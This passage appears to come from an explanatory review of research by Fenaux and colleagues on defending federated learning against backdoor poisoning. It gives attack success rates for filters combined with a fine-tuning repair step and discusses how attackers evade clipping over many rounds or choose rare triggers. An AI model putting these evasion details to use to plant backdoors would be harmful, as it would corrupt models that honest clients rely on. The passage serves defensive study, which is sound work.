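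Fenaux and colleagues then added repair to six of these defences. Their repair method fine-tunes the model on clean data at a learning rate that is very high at first, and caps the size of each gradient so that this doesn't destroy the weights. They treat an ASR below 50% as a successful defence. Three combinations met that standard even with eight malicious clients out of 20:

| Filter used with repair | ASR, IID data | Clean accuracy, IID data | ASR, non-IID data | Clean accuracy, non-IID data |
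|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.7% | 74.9% | 12.6% | 70.1% |
| Krum | 26.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 73.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.5% | 79.6% | 37.9% | 74.3% |

Multi-Metrics scores updates by combining two distance measures with cosine similarity. The same three combinations held on MNIST, with attack success rates between 12% and 37%.

Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations undefeated, which is true only by the 50% standard. A trigger that works once in three attempts could still be useful to an attacker who can try again. The same defences brought the ASR down to 3% or 4% against ordinary versions of the split trigger, Neurotoxin and a fixed patch, so the stronger attacker clearly kept part of its backdoor. The combinations also lowered accuracy by five to ten points from the 84.6% that the undefended model reached on IID data with eight attackers present.

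The other three combinations failed. Two used versions of a median rule and broke with two malicious clients, as they had without repair. The third used norm clipping, and repair raised the number of malicious clients needed to break it from one to four. With four malicious clients out of 20, the ASR was 67.9%. This result matters for systems with secure aggregation because clipping is the only one of the six rules that a server could enforce there with proofs like those in RoFL, without comparing the clients' updates.

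All the combinations need clean data on the server. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, which is slightly less than one client held. They suggest the data could come from a trusted client, a public source or users who opt in. This is plausible for photographs but harder for hospital records. Even where such data exist, they will mostly contain common cases, so fine-tuning on them may weaken what the model learned from honest clients with rare data.

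The conjecture remains unproved. The experiments support it only if the attacks were close to the best possible. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attack optimal against a filter is also optimal against the same filter with repair, but they don't prove that their attacks were optimal against the filters. They tested two image datasets and left text and audio to later work.

A single number also may not be enough to describe an attack. δ measures the deviation in one round, but small changes add up, as they did when the attacker in the two-feature model stayed within a clipping bound for 50 rounds. A repair method that can undo one such step may not be able to undo 50. And if the server's clean data always have x₂ = 0, fine-tuning doesn't change w₂, so δ₂ is zero and the gap closes only if the filter stops every deviation, however small. Real networks don't separate ordinary inputs from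 triggers so cleanly, which is probably why fine-tuning worked as well as it did in these experiments, but an attacker who chooses a rare enough input comes closer to the case where x₂ is always zero in the clean data.
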